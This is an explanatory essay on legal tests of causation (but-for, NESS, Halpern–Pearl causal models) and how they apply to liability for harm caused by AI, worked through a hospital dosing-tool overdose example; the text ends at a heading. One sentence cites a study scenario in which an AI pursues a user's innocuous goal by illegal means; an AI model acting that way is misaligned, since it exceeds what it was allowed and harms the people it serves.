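# The Halpern–Pearl Definition of Causation, the But-For Test and Liability for Harm Done by AI

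## How the law asks what caused a harm

Before a court can hold a person liable for a harm, it must find that the person's conduct caused it. In tort, the law of civil wrongs, liability usually means paying damages; in criminal law it means punishment. Lawyers and philosophers have long proposed tests for causation, and computer scientists joined them around 2001. The tests give the same answer for simple events, such as one driver hitting one pedestrian, but different answers when several things went wrong together, as happens in many harms involving AI systems.

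Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to recommend drug doses. For one patient, the tool recommends ten times the correct dose. An alert in the hospital's prescribing software should flag any dose that far out of range, but it fails. A nurse gives the dose, and the patient is permanently injured.

The patient might sue the developer, who built the AI system; the deployer, here the hospital, which put it into service; or the user, here the nurse, who consulted it and acted on the answer. The patient cannot sue the AI system itself. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains that AI systems have no legal personality in England and Wales, so a claimant has to find a person or a company behind the output. Ordinary judgment may not help much with that search, because people may blame the AI itself. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*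 (2026), participants read about a human who set an innocuous goal and an AI that pursued it by illegal means, and they rated the AI higher than the human on both causation and blame.

The developer of an AI system is often several firms. In the Law Commission's hospital example, a healthcare provider hires a company to build a diagnostic system. The company takes a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) from another firm and trains it further on data that a specialist supplier helped to prepare. Another firm writes the surrounding software. The data supplier may have had a large influence on what the system does despite having no contact with patients, while the hospital may have had little say in the design of a system it can switch off at any moment.

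The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal panel chaired by one of England's most senior judges, issued a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the panel thinks careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. It thinks foundation model developers are less exposed, at least where someone put their models to unforeseeable or poorly tested uses. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the panel's example of a public hospital trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool. The trust cannot delegate its duty to protect the patient, so it cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute to the damages.

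### Where causation sits in a claim

The patient's most obvious claim is negligence. The standard jury instruction in California, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), requires the claimant to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant was harmed, and that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. English law likewise requires that the defendant's breach of duty caused the harm. Under either law, if the hospital's fault was that it never tested the alert, the patient must show that the missing test contributed to the injury, not just that the hospital bought the tool and the tool erred.

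In product liability, the claimant must prove a defect instead of carelessness. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software counts as a product, and the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so it doesn't cover a dosing tool already in use by then. American law also has strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* explains that a manufacturer can be liable for an unsafe defect even if no one traces the defect to an identifiable failure. English law is narrower for now. Freshfields report that the Taskforce expects its strict regime to apply to AI mainly inside physical products. Under all of these regimes, a patient who proves that the tool was defective must still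 prove that the defect caused the injury.

Criminal law requires causation only for offences that include a result. The Law Commission's example is causing death by careless driving, whereas careless driving is an offence even if no one is hurt. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a federal law that set a minimum sentence of 20 years for selling certain drugs if death "results from" their use. Joshua Banka had died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he bought from Marcus Burrage. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to his death. Neither could say that Banka would have lived without it, though one thought his death would have been much less likely. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, but the Supreme Court reversed because it read the statute as requiring more.

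In a civil claim, the claimant must prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. *California Civil Jury Instruction CACI 200*, in a copy of the official wording published by the law firm California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer, requires jurors who cannot decide to find that the party with the burden did not prove the point. A prosecutor must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose an expert estimates a 70 percent chance that the patient would have escaped injury if the alert had fired. On that evidence alone, a civil court could find that the patient was injured because the alert failed, but a criminal court could not.

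A standard of proof sets how sure a court must be that the defendant caused the harm, and a causal test defines what counts as causing it. The two are easy to confuse in AI cases because the evidence is often so poor. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test vehicle in Arizona in 2018, where even a detailed investigation may not settle whether the trouble lay in human oversight, the programming of the sensors or the wider system. A better definition of "cause" would not have supplied the missing facts, though the court would have needed a definition even if it had them all.

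### Factual cause, proximate cause and general tendencies

Courts divide causation into two questions. The first, factual cause, is whether the defendant's conduct brought about the harm. The second, proximate cause (also called legal cause), is whether that conduct is connected closely enough to the harm to justify holding the defendant liable.

Without the question of proximate cause, the law would trace responsibility back almost indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that oxygen over England and timber in Scotland were both probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but nobody would list them among its causes. In much the same way, the university that taught the dosing tool's engineers was probably necessary for the overdose, but nobody would call it a cause either. Cases are harder when an act leads to harm in an unusual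 way. In the English case *Regina v. Blaue*, a man stabbed a woman who then refused treatment on religious grounds, knowing that the refusal would kill her. Whether he legally caused her death is a question of proximate cause. Theorists disagree about whether courts answer such questions by finding facts or by making policy.

The law relies heavily on foreseeability here, and AI makes it somewhat harder to apply. The Law Commission imagines a cleaning robot that passes an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant, for reasons nobody can discover. Its makers could argue that they could not have foreseen this. Under English negligence law, however, even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be. It is enough to foresee that a robot moving around an infant might hurt the infant somehow. The makers' better defence is that they took every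 reasonable precaution and so breached no duty. There is still a worry that this approach to foreseeability makes almost any harm from an unpredictable system foreseeable.

The rival tests of causation mostly concern factual cause, which the U.S. Supreme Court called "actual cause" in *Burrage*. Philosophers and computer scientists use "actual cause" differently, to mean the cause of one particular event, as opposed to a general tendency such as "smoking causes cancer". From here on, the phrase has this second meaning. The law needs actual causes because it assigns blame for particular events, as *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) observes.

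General and actual causation can each be present without the other, so statistics about a tool are relevant to whether it caused a particular injury but don't settle the question. A study might show that hospitals with the dosing tool have more overdoses than hospitals without it, yet this patient might have overdosed because someone wrote down the wrong dose. Or the tool might halve the number of overdoses across the country, and its bad recommendation might still have injured this patient.

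### The cases that test every theory

A handful of patterns recur throughout the literature, because a definition that handles one of them tends to stumble on another.

- Joint causes that are each needed: a lorry stands unlit on a dark road and an inattentive driver runs into it, where either lights or attention would have prevented the crash.
- Symmetric overdetermination: two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone.
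- Threshold cases: three factories each put the same amount of waste into a river, and any two of the discharges would have been enough to poison it.
- Pre-emption: a fire burns down a house shortly before another fire, just as large, reaches the spot.
- Omissions: a lifeguard on duty stays in the chair and a swimmer drowns.

Small changes in the facts can move a case from one pattern to another, even when the AI system behaves in exactly the same way. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report an example from the Taskforce's statement in which two waste plants, one run by human staff and one by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold. If neither discharge would have crossed the threshold alone, they are joint causes and each was needed. If the threshold was low enough for either discharge to cross it alone, the case is symmetric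 overdetermination. If a third identical plant is added to the first version, it becomes a threshold case, in which no single plant was needed.

The hospital overdose seems to be a case of joint causes, since it took both a bad recommendation and an alert that failed. It is also a case of omission, because the alert contributed by not going off. The case would look different if the nurse had been about to misread the chart and give a tenfold dose even without the recommendation.

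### Causal models

Words such as "enough" and "needed" can be ambiguous in a claim about causes. A causal model is a way to write the claim down explicitly. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) introduces the method with a forest fire that lightning or an arsonist's match might have started.

The model begins with variables, which represent things that could have gone one way or another. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not. Likewise, MD is 1 if the arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if there is a forest fire. Equations then specify how one variable's value depends on the values of others. In a case of overdetermination, either source is enough to start a fire, and the equation is FF = max(L, MD). FF takes the larger of the two values, so it is 1 if either L or MD is 1. In a case of joint causes, the wood is so wet that it takes both sources to start a fire.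 The equation is then FF = min(L, MD), and FF is 1 only if both L and MD are 1.

An equation of this kind works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. Lightning sets the value of the fire variable, but a fire that starts some other way does not make lightning strike.

The values at the start of the chain come from background facts that the modeller takes as given, such as the weather that brings the lightning or the state of mind that moves the arsonist. Together these facts make up the context. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the value of every other variable, and one can find those values by solving the equations in order. In Halpern's framework, only variables with equations of their own can be causes. If the modeller puts oxygen into the context or leaves it out of the model, oxygen cannot count as a cause of the fire. Halpern suggests this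 as one way to understand lawyers' old distinction between causes and mere conditions.

A model of the overdose needs five variables. T is 1 if the tool recommends the tenfold dose, W is 1 if the alert is working, A is 1 if the alert fires, N is 1 if the nurse gives the tenfold dose, and H is 1 if the patient is harmed. The context consists of two facts: u₁ is whatever made the tool err, and u₂ is whatever disabled the alert.

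| Variable | Equation | What happened | With the alert forced to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (tool recommends tenfold dose) | T = u₁ | 1 | 1 |
| W (alert in working order) | W = u₂ | 0 | 0 |
| A (alert fires) | A = min(T, W) | 0 | 1 |
| N (nurse gives tenfold dose) | N = min(T, 1 − A) | 1 | 0 |
| H (patient suffers harm) | H = N | 1 | 0 |

In the actual context, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, so T = 1 and W = 0. The alert fires only if there is a bad dose to catch and the alert works, so A = min(1, 0) = 0. The nurse gives the tenfold dose if the tool recommends it and no alert fires, so N = min(1, 1 − 0) = 1. The patient is therefore harmed (H = 1).

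To work out what would have happened if the alert had fired, we use an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value by overriding its equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. Here A = 1 replaces A = min(T, W). The tool still recommends the tenfold dose, so T = 1. Then N = min(1, 1 − 1) = 0, and H = 0, so in this model the patient would have been unharmed.

The procedure deliberately keeps W at 0 throughout, even though a broken alert that fires sounds like a contradiction. An investigator who found a record of the alert firing would infer that it worked and revise W. An intervention does not support that inference, because it changes the alert's behaviour by some outside means that the model does not describe, and it affects only what follows from that behaviour.

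Halpern argues that it isn't circular to define causes with a model that already has causal relations in it, because the equations only describe what would happen under interventions and do not yet identify the actual cause of anything. The forest fire example supports him, since two people can agree that the lightning and the match both occurred, and that either was enough to start the fire, and still disagree about whether the match caused it.

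In court, though, much of the dispute would be over the equations. The equation for N assumes that the nurse would have heeded the alert. The alert's supplier would argue that nurses routinely dismiss such warnings and that this one would have been dismissed too. Courts faced this difficulty long before software. In *New York Central RR. v. Grimstad*, a crewman fell from a tug that had no life preserver and drowned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to say that the missing life preserver mattered, one would have to know whether anyone would have thought to use it, thrown it in time, and thrown it near enough for him to reach.

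The choice of variables matters as much. The five-variable model has no variable for whether the nurse checked the dose against a reference book, so in that model the failure to check cannot be a cause of the injury, whatever definition of cause one adopts. A lawyer for the developer would insist on adding that variable. Pre-emption shows this more starkly. In an example that Halpern takes from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering has the equation "the bottle shatters if either throws", which would be the same if the rocks landed together. To represent Suzy's rock arriving first, the modeller has to add variables for whose rock hits. Halpern considers it a merit of the approach that it shifts disputes to the question of which model fits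 the world better. That seems fair, as long as people remember that a precise model can still be disputed.

Models also distinguish uncertainty about the equations, such as whether smoking causes cancer, from uncertainty about the context, such as whether a particular patient smoked. A court hearing the overdose case may face both, because it may not know how nurses respond to alerts or whether this alert was already broken that morning. Once causation has been defined, one can assign probabilities to these possibilities and calculate the probability that one event caused another, which is the quantity a standard of proof applies to.

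There are five main views on how the law should decide what caused a harm. Defenders of the but-for test hold that conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, and that courts should depart from this test only in exceptional cases. Supporters of the NESS test, which *AUDITA* (2026) adopts as the legal standard for auditing autonomous systems, hold that conduct caused a harm if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, A caused B if B depends on A when suitable other variables are held fixed. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) presents this definition as a generalisation of the but-for idea to pre-emption and overdetermination. Others doubt that any formula will work and would have courts ultimately judge whether the conduct actually contributed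 to the harm. Reformers would rather change the rules of proof than the definition. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, argues in CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) that it should be easier to prove what caused an AI harm.

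## The but-for test and the case for keeping it

Courts in England and America start with the but-for test and usually need no other. Under this test, conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* adopts the test in section 26 as the general definition of factual cause. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and American courts often follow its restatements, although they are not required to.

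Much of the test's appeal is that it isolates whether the defendant made a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with blame. We blame people more for causing a bad result than for merely trying to, so it seems we should care whether the result would have happened anyway. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, argues that ordinary people already think this way when they look back at an event. Someone who drops a shoe and asks "Did I wake you?" wants to know whether the other person would otherwise have stayed asleep. People ask what is enough when they make predictions, as when a driver checks the fuel gauge to see whether there is enough petrol to reach the next station. A court in a tort case always looks back, so Robertson thinks it need not ask what was enough.

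Jurors can also apply the test without any theory of causation. Suppose a speeding driver hits a pedestrian and argues that even a driver going at a safe speed could not have stopped in time. The judge can tell the jurors to find causation if the pedestrian would probably have escaped injury had the driver kept to a safe speed.

The test is less demanding than it may sound, because a but-for cause need not be the only cause or even the main one. According to the American Law Institute's commentary, the other causes may be innocent or wrongful, known or unknown. In the model of the hospital overdose, forcing the alert to fire spares the patient, and so does setting T to 0 (the tool does not recommend the tenfold dose). The bad recommendation and the silent alert are both but-for causes, so neither the developer nor the hospital can deny causation by blaming the other.

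### Correcting the breach and nothing else

The standard English illustration is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968). At about 8 am on New Year's Day 1966, three night watchmen came to the hospital's emergency department and told a nurse that they had been vomiting since drinking tea at about 5. The doctor on duty did not see them, but told the nurse by telephone to send them home to be treated by their own doctors. One of them, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning within about five hours, and his widow sued.

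The judge found that the hospital had breached its duty of care, but the widow lost because the breach had not caused her husband's death. To decide this, the judge had to consider what would have happened that morning with a careful doctor, who would have examined Barnett and admitted him. He found that even then there was little or no chance that the staff would have given the antidote in time.

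Robertson sets out the but-for test in four steps. The court identifies the injury, then the allegedly negligent conduct. It imagines that conduct corrected just enough to stop being negligent, with everything else unchanged. Finally, it asks whether the claimant would probably have escaped the injury. The judge in the arsenic case changed no more than this, and did not imagine that the hospital was absent or that a brilliant doctor guessed arsenic at once.

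The result of the but-for test can depend on the court correcting only the negligent part of the defendant's conduct. Pedrick, in *Causation, the "Who Done It" Issue, and Arno Becht*, discusses a small child who darts in front of a drunk driver when even a skilled driver could not have avoided the collision. The child would have been unhurt if the driver had not been there, but the same driver would have hit the child even when sober. Wright and Puppe (2016), who criticize the but-for test in *Causation*, also insist that the "wrongful aspect" of the conduct must have caused the injury. In practice courts are less strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they let defendants off on this ground only occasionally and inconsistently. Pedrick quotes another torts scholar, Wayne Thode, who predicted that a court would "strive mightily" to uphold a jury's verdict against the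 drunk driver because public policy against drunk driving is so strong.

In a claim about an AI system, then, the court should normally imagine the breach or defect corrected and the rest of the system unchanged. Suppose the overdosed patient sues the developer and alleges three breaches, each of which requires a different counterfactual: the developer trained the tool on poorly checked dosing records, built no upper dose limit into it, and never warned hospitals that it was unreliable for patients with kidney disease, which this patient has.

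For the training data, the court has to imagine the same tool trained on properly checked records and ask what it would have recommended for this patient. A tenfold error looks like a misplaced decimal point, so the patient has a plausible case if the records for this drug were full of them. But if the bad records all concerned some other drug, the retrained tool might well have made the same mistake. There may also be no single answer, since many AI systems can give different outputs to the same question.

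The dose limit is easier to test. The tool would have made the same error with a limit in place, and an engineer could check whether the limit would have caught it. But the court must decide where a careful developer would have set the limit. If the patient was a small child, a tenfold dose might have passed a single limit based on the largest adult dose, and a careful developer could have used such a limit. If the limit would have blocked the dose, the court must still consider what the nurse would have done next. Most likely the nurse would have worked out the dose by hand and got it right.

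A warning would not have changed the tool or its recommendation, so the patient has to prove that the hospital would have passed the warning on, and that the nurse would have read it and checked the dose. Robertson describes a similar case, in which a man hurts himself by using a product dangerously and sues the manufacturer for not warning him. If he admits that he would not have read a warning, the judge will probably decide the case against him without leaving causation to the jury.

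The patient could easily win on the dose limit and lose on the other two allegations, although the tool, the output and the injury are the same in all three. Claimants therefore have good reason to look for a breach whose counterfactual they can prove. The simple model of the overdose cannot separate the three allegations, because setting T to 0 represents a tool that does not make the error, and none of the three corrections guarantees that.

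In a claim against the developer, the but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had built the tool carefully or, in a product liability claim, if the tool had lacked the defect. The developer might prefer a comparison with a hospital that had no AI tool, particularly if the tool has halved overdoses overall, but that comparison fits only if the alleged breach was using the tool. A patient might allege that breach against a hospital if no careful hospital would have adopted the tool.

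### *Burrage* and the ordinary meaning of "results from"

*Burrage v. United States* is a forceful judicial defence of the but-for test, in a case where the test worked against the prosecution. Joshua Banka smoked marijuana and injected stolen oxycodone before he bought heroin from Burrage. He injected the heroin several times that day and overnight, and his wife found him dead in the morning. A toxicologist found several drugs in his body, but only morphine, a product of heroin, was above the normal therapeutic level. The state medical examiner gave the cause of death as "mixed drug intoxication". The experts could not say that Banka would have lived without the heroin, and would not say that the heroin alone was enough to kill him.

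The government argued that the death "resulted from" the heroin because the heroin was part of a combination of drugs that was a but-for cause of the death. It pointed out that at least 46 percent of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument and held that the 20-year minimum sentence applies only if the drug was a but-for cause of the death, at least where the drug was not enough to kill on its own. All nine justices voted to reverse.

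Justice Scalia's opinion relied mainly on ordinary language. If a baseball team wins 1–0 after its first batter hits a home run, everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run, even though it also took good pitching. If the team wins 5–2, it would be odd to say that. Congress could have written "contributes to" or enacted a special rule for concurrent causes, as five states had, but it chose words that normally mean but-for causation. The opinion also relied on the rule that American courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

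Scalia also criticized the "contributing cause" test as too vague for criminal law. Read literally, it would cover any contribution, however small. The government said the test would exclude trivial ones but could not say how large a contribution had to be. Since the evidence in such cases often comes as probabilities, Scalia asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50 percent more likely, or 15 percent, or 5. He also doubted that the but-for test would defeat many prosecutions, since experts had identified one drug as a but-for cause in other mixed-drug deaths. A seller whose drug was not a but-for cause would still face up to 20 years in prison for the sale.

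The historical part of the opinion is weaker. Sperino (2023), in *The Causation Canon*, says the presumption that causal words in statutes mean but-for causation dates from 2013, one year before *Burrage*, and was not certain until 2020. The Court has called such principles ancient, but Sperino thinks a quick look at its own cases from the past forty years would disprove this. Johnson (2016), in *Cause-in-Fact After Burrage v. United States*, disputes the claim that state courts usually read similar criminal statutes the same way. Many of them convict a defendant who merely contributed to a death or hastened it "even by a moment". *Burrage* does not bind those courts when they interpret their own states' laws. Weinstein (2019), in *When Cause-in-Fact Is, in Fact, Not the Solution*, argues that the decision did not even narrow the federal sentencing rule.

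The claim about ordinary language is one that researchers can test, and Macleod (2019), in *Ordinary Causation*, did so with a nationally representative survey of nearly 1,500 Americans eligible for jury service. The survey covered the drug statute in *Burrage* along with laws on employment discrimination and hate crimes. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes the design. Participants read a short story modelled on one of the Court's cases, for example one in which an employer fires an older worker and both age and another reason could explain it. They then said whether the employer fired the worker "because of" age. Each story had four versions, and Macleod assigned participants to them at random:

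| Version of the story | Would the worker have kept the job if age had played no part? | Would age alone have led to the firing? |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | Yes | Yes |
| Necessary but not sufficient | Yes | No |
| Sufficient but not necessary | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

If "because of" ordinarily means but-for causation, people should say yes in the first two versions and no in the last two. But a sizeable majority found causation even when the factor was neither necessary nor sufficient. Whether the factor was sufficient affected the answers much more than whether it was necessary. Macleod concluded that most people understand this language to mean something like "substantial factor", the looser test that the Court had rejected.

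These results seriously weaken the argument from ordinary language, including Robertson's version, since people looking back at an event evidently do care about what was enough to cause it. They weaken the rest of the opinion in *Burrage* less. A jury may be comfortable with "substantial factor" and still have no idea whether a 15 percent increase in risk is substantial. It is also unclear what the participants were judging. Wright and Puppe point out that people use causal words in everyday speech partly to pick out the contribution that seems most significant in the context. Someone who says that an employer fired a worker "because of" age may partly mean that the employer deserves blame. In the survey, people's moral preferences also tracked sufficiency more than but-for causation, which would fit that explanation but would equally fit the view that people think sufficiency is what should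 matter.

### Where the test gives the wrong answer

Even defenders of the but-for test accept that it sometimes fails. In the example of the two merging fires, either fire alone would have burned the house, so the test counts neither as a cause.

Robertson describes a modern version, *Sanders v. American Body Armor*. Someone shot a policeman twice within a split second, once in the abdomen and once in the chest, and an expert testified that both wounds were fatal. His bulletproof vest should have stopped the shot to the chest but failed, and it did not cover the abdomen. The trial judge ruled for the vest's supplier because the policeman would have died anyway. The appeal court rejected that reasoning but still found for the supplier on grounds of proximate cause.

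Pre-emption is also awkward for the but-for test. In Johnson's example, Bob poisons Mary's tea and she drinks it, but Dave shoots her dead before the poison can work. Everyone agrees that Dave killed her, yet the poison would have killed her without the shot. A common response is to take the time of death into account, since Mary would have lived a little longer if Dave hadn't shot her. This gives the right answer about Dave, but it needs a restriction. A doctor who treats a dying patient and delays the death from noon until one o'clock is a but-for cause of "death at one o'clock", but nobody wants to say that the doctor killed the patient. The rule in many state courts avoids this by counting only conduct that hastens death.

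Timing does not help if the backup cause would have produced the same harm at the same moment. Suppose the nurse in the overdose case would have misread the patient's chart and given the same tenfold dose at the same time, whatever the tool recommended. The tool's error is then not a but-for cause of the injury, even though the nurse in fact followed the tool.

The test also works poorly for some combinations of omissions. In *Saunders System v. Adams*, an Alabama case from 1928, a company leased out a car whose brakes did not work, and the driver hit someone without pressing the brake pedal. Working brakes would not have prevented the accident because the driver did not use them, and neither would pressing the pedal, because the brakes did not work, so the court's reasoning cleared both the company and the driver. An alert that never fires and a nurse who dismisses every alert would present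 the same problem.

### How courts patch it

American courts dealt with merging fires by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under the Institute's second restatement, a court could find that a negligent fire was a substantial factor if another fire was also burning and each was enough to do the damage. Robertson approves of this rule as long as courts limit it to cases where the defendant's conduct and the other cause were each enough to cause the harm alone and were roughly equal in size.

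Courts often have not kept the "substantial factor" test narrow. Robertson complains that they use it whenever several causes are present, even in cases the but-for test would handle easily. The second restatement also used the phrase for proximate cause, and Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center notes that people confuse the rule about fires with the "substantial factor" theory used in toxic exposure cases. Weigand, a practising lawyer, has urged courts to be more restrained about substituting the phrase for but-for causation. The highest court of Massachusetts has largely done so. Garmisa (2021) reports that the court concluded the but-for test is the right one in most cases, "including those involving multiple alleged causes".

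The Institute's third restatement drops the phrase and adds section 27 as an exception to section 26. Under section 27, if several acts occur and each would have been a but-for cause of the same harm at the same time had the others not occurred, each counts as a factual cause. Both fires now qualify, and Sebok (2024) notes that the section also covers a negligent fire that merges with an innocent one. Section 27 would not obviously help in the case of the nurse who was about to misread the chart, because the misreading never occurred.

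The official commentary extends section 27 much further. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case that Robertson discusses, 26 mill owners each put a trivial amount of pollution into a creek and together ruined it. Suppose that it took 20 mills to ruin the creek, so that no single mill was necessary or sufficient. According to the commentary, an act can be a cause if it was necessary to at least one set of acts that was sufficient for the harm. Each mill was necessary to a set made up of itself and 19 others, so each is a cause.

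Robertson thinks this proves too much. He imagines eight people who independently lean on a parked car and push it off a mountain. Seven each supply 33 percent of the force needed, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1 percent. Any three of the others supply 99 percent, so Harriet's push is necessary to complete a sufficient set, and she counts as a cause. Robertson says she should not, because her push was neither sufficient nor substantial. The Institute agrees that someone like Harriet should escape liability, but would excuse her only at the later stage of deciding how far liability extends. That seems the cleaner solution, since Harriet did push the car, but it means the causal test alone no longer screens out trivial contributions.

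Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains how the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms treats "material contribution", an idea in English law. If several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself, it may be enough to prove that a defendant "materially contributed to the damage". Courts already accept this in some industrial disease and clinical negligence claims, and the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed it as a more general principle. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI. It would help a claimant if three AI-run plants polluted their river and any two of the discharges were enough to poison it. The overdosed patient needs it less, because the bad recommendation and the silent alert were each necessary.

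The High Court of Australia departed further from the test in *March v Stramare* (1991). A truck had stopped in the middle of an Adelaide street in the early hours, with its hazard lights on, so that workers could unload it. A drunk driver ran into it and sued. The but-for test was met, since there would have been no crash without the truck. The court held that the driver's own drunkenness did not relieve the defendants of liability, and it restored a judgment that assigned them 30 percent of the responsibility. Chief Justice Mason said that the but-for test was useful but could not be the exclusive test, and that judges had to rely on common sense and sometimes on value judgments. Justice McHugh agreed with the result but wanted to keep but-for as the only test of causation and to treat any further limit on liability openly as policy. New South Wales later restored the but-for question by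 statute, with an exception for special cases.

### Are the patches ad hoc?

Critics object that these repairs have no principle behind them. Pedrick reports that the legal scholars Arno Becht and Frank Miller made this objection in 1961 to the exception for merging fires. If a cause must be necessary, the only apparent reason to exempt two fires is that we already know what answer we want. The repairs also do not extend reliably to new cases. For the car without brakes, the torts scholar William Prosser suggested holding each party liable for destroying the victim's claim against the other. This is ingenious, but few scholars and even fewer courts have supported it.

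Another proposed repair to the but-for test could easily undo it. Johnson reports that the chief drafter of the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, wanted to handle simultaneous gunshots by describing the result more precisely. The victim would have died without the first shot, but would not have died "from two bullet wounds". Each shot is then a but-for cause. By the same reasoning, Banka would not have died from that mixture of drugs without Burrage's heroin. Johnson concludes that the refined test is at least as broad as the "contribution" test that the Supreme Court rejected. A defender of the but-for test therefore needs a reason to describe the harm in detail in the shooting case but not in the drug case.

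Wright and Puppe think that necessity is a reliable sign of causation only when there is no overdetermination, and that the trouble comes from treating this special case as the general rule. They also argue that terms such as "substantial factor" and "material contribution" confuse whether the conduct contributed to the harm with whether it contributed enough to deserve liability.

Defenders reply that the difficult cases are rare. Pedrick cites an estimate by the Canadian scholar Cecil Wright that factual causation might be an issue in one case in a thousand, and remarks that borderline situations are more common in law school exams than in real life. If so, it may be reasonable to accept a few untidy exceptions in order to keep a test that jurors can use in the other 999 cases. Robertson's worry about "substantial factor" supports this, because courts that adopted a looser test for the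 rare cases went on to use it in ordinary ones. Some of the exceptions also rest on the principle that wrongdoers should not escape liability by pointing to each other's wrongs. That principle explains why both defendants should pay when two negligent fires merge, but not why a defendant should pay when lightning started the other fire.

Wright's estimate dates from 1948 and describes tort litigation as a whole. The problem may be far more common in some fields. A court might have had to ask which drug made the difference in each death in the government's 46 percent, though not all of those deaths were overdetermined. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI harms. A low figure would support using the but-for test only as a default, because a judge faced with two merging fires would still need a reason to count both as causes.

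## The NESS test

The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", counts conduct as a cause if it was necessary to complete a set of conditions sufficient for the harm, even if another complete set was also present. The conduct need not have been necessary for the harm itself. This gives a judge a reason to count both of two merging fires as causes, and the same reason applies to a fire that burns alone.

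### From Hart and Honoré to Wright

For a spark to burn down a house, there must also be oxygen, dry timber and no heavy rain. Wright and Puppe trace the NESS test back to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1843 that laws of nature connect an effect with a whole set of conditions like these, so science has no basis for calling one of them the cause and the rest mere conditions. Mill also saw that different sets can produce the same kind of effect, such as a death. But he assumed that only one set would be complete on any particular occasion, and the case of merging fires shows that this is wrong.

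H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré dropped the assumption in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They pointed out that a condition can be necessary in a weaker sense than the but-for sense: "it is necessary because it is required to complete this set". This was only a preliminary step for them, and lawyers paid little attention to it. Their main project was to work out from ordinary language which of the many relevant conditions people single out as causes.

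Philosophers usually credit the idea to J. L. Mackie, who in 1965 described a cause as an "INUS condition", an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. A dropped match is insufficient to burn down a house, but it may be a necessary part of a sufficient set that also includes oxygen and dry timber. The set is unnecessary because houses can burn down in other ways. Mackie used this account, which resembles the NESS test, only to describe general laws. For particular events he used the but-for test. He would call the two merging fires together a cause but deny that either was one, which Wright and Puppe consider illogical.

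Ingeborg Puppe in Germany (1980) and Richard Wright in the United States (1985) then proposed the weaker kind of necessity as the test for particular events. Neither knew of the other's work. Wright named the test, and Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, quotes a careful statement of it that Wright published in 2011. In substance, A caused B if and only if there is a set of conditions such that:

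1. every condition in the set, including A, actually held before B;
2. the whole set was sufficient for B;
3. the set without A was not sufficient for B.

The third requirement excludes irrelevant facts. If we add the front door's colour to a set that is sufficient to burn down the house, the set remains sufficient, but it would be sufficient without the colour too. In *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, Wright later expanded the name as "necessary for the sufficiency of a sufficient set". This is clumsier but clearer, because A must be necessary for the set's sufficiency but need not be necessary for the harm.

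Wright's main argument for the NESS test is that one rule covers both ordinary and overdetermined cases. If only one sufficient set was complete, anything necessary to that set was also necessary for the harm, so the NESS test and the but-for test agree. In the hospital overdose, the set contains the bad recommendation, the silent alert and a nurse who follows recommendations unless warned. If any one of these is removed, the rest are no longer sufficient. On this view, the but-for test and the special rule for merging fires are shortcuts for applying the NESS test, each to one kind of case.

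Wright and Puppe also object to having courts speculate about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a speeding driver would have been driving more slowly or playing golf. They quote Leon Green, an older torts scholar, who complained that such questions "take the eye off the ball". The NESS test is supposed to direct attention to how the harm actually came about.

The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the NESS test often requires the same evidence as the but-for test. Suppose the alert's supplier says that this nurse dismissed every alert. If that is true, the recommendation and the nurse's habits were sufficient for the overdose, and the alert's silence was not a necessary element of that set. To prove that the silence was necessary to some sufficient set, the patient must show that the nurse responded to alerts, which the but-for test also requires.

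### Two fires and seven polluters

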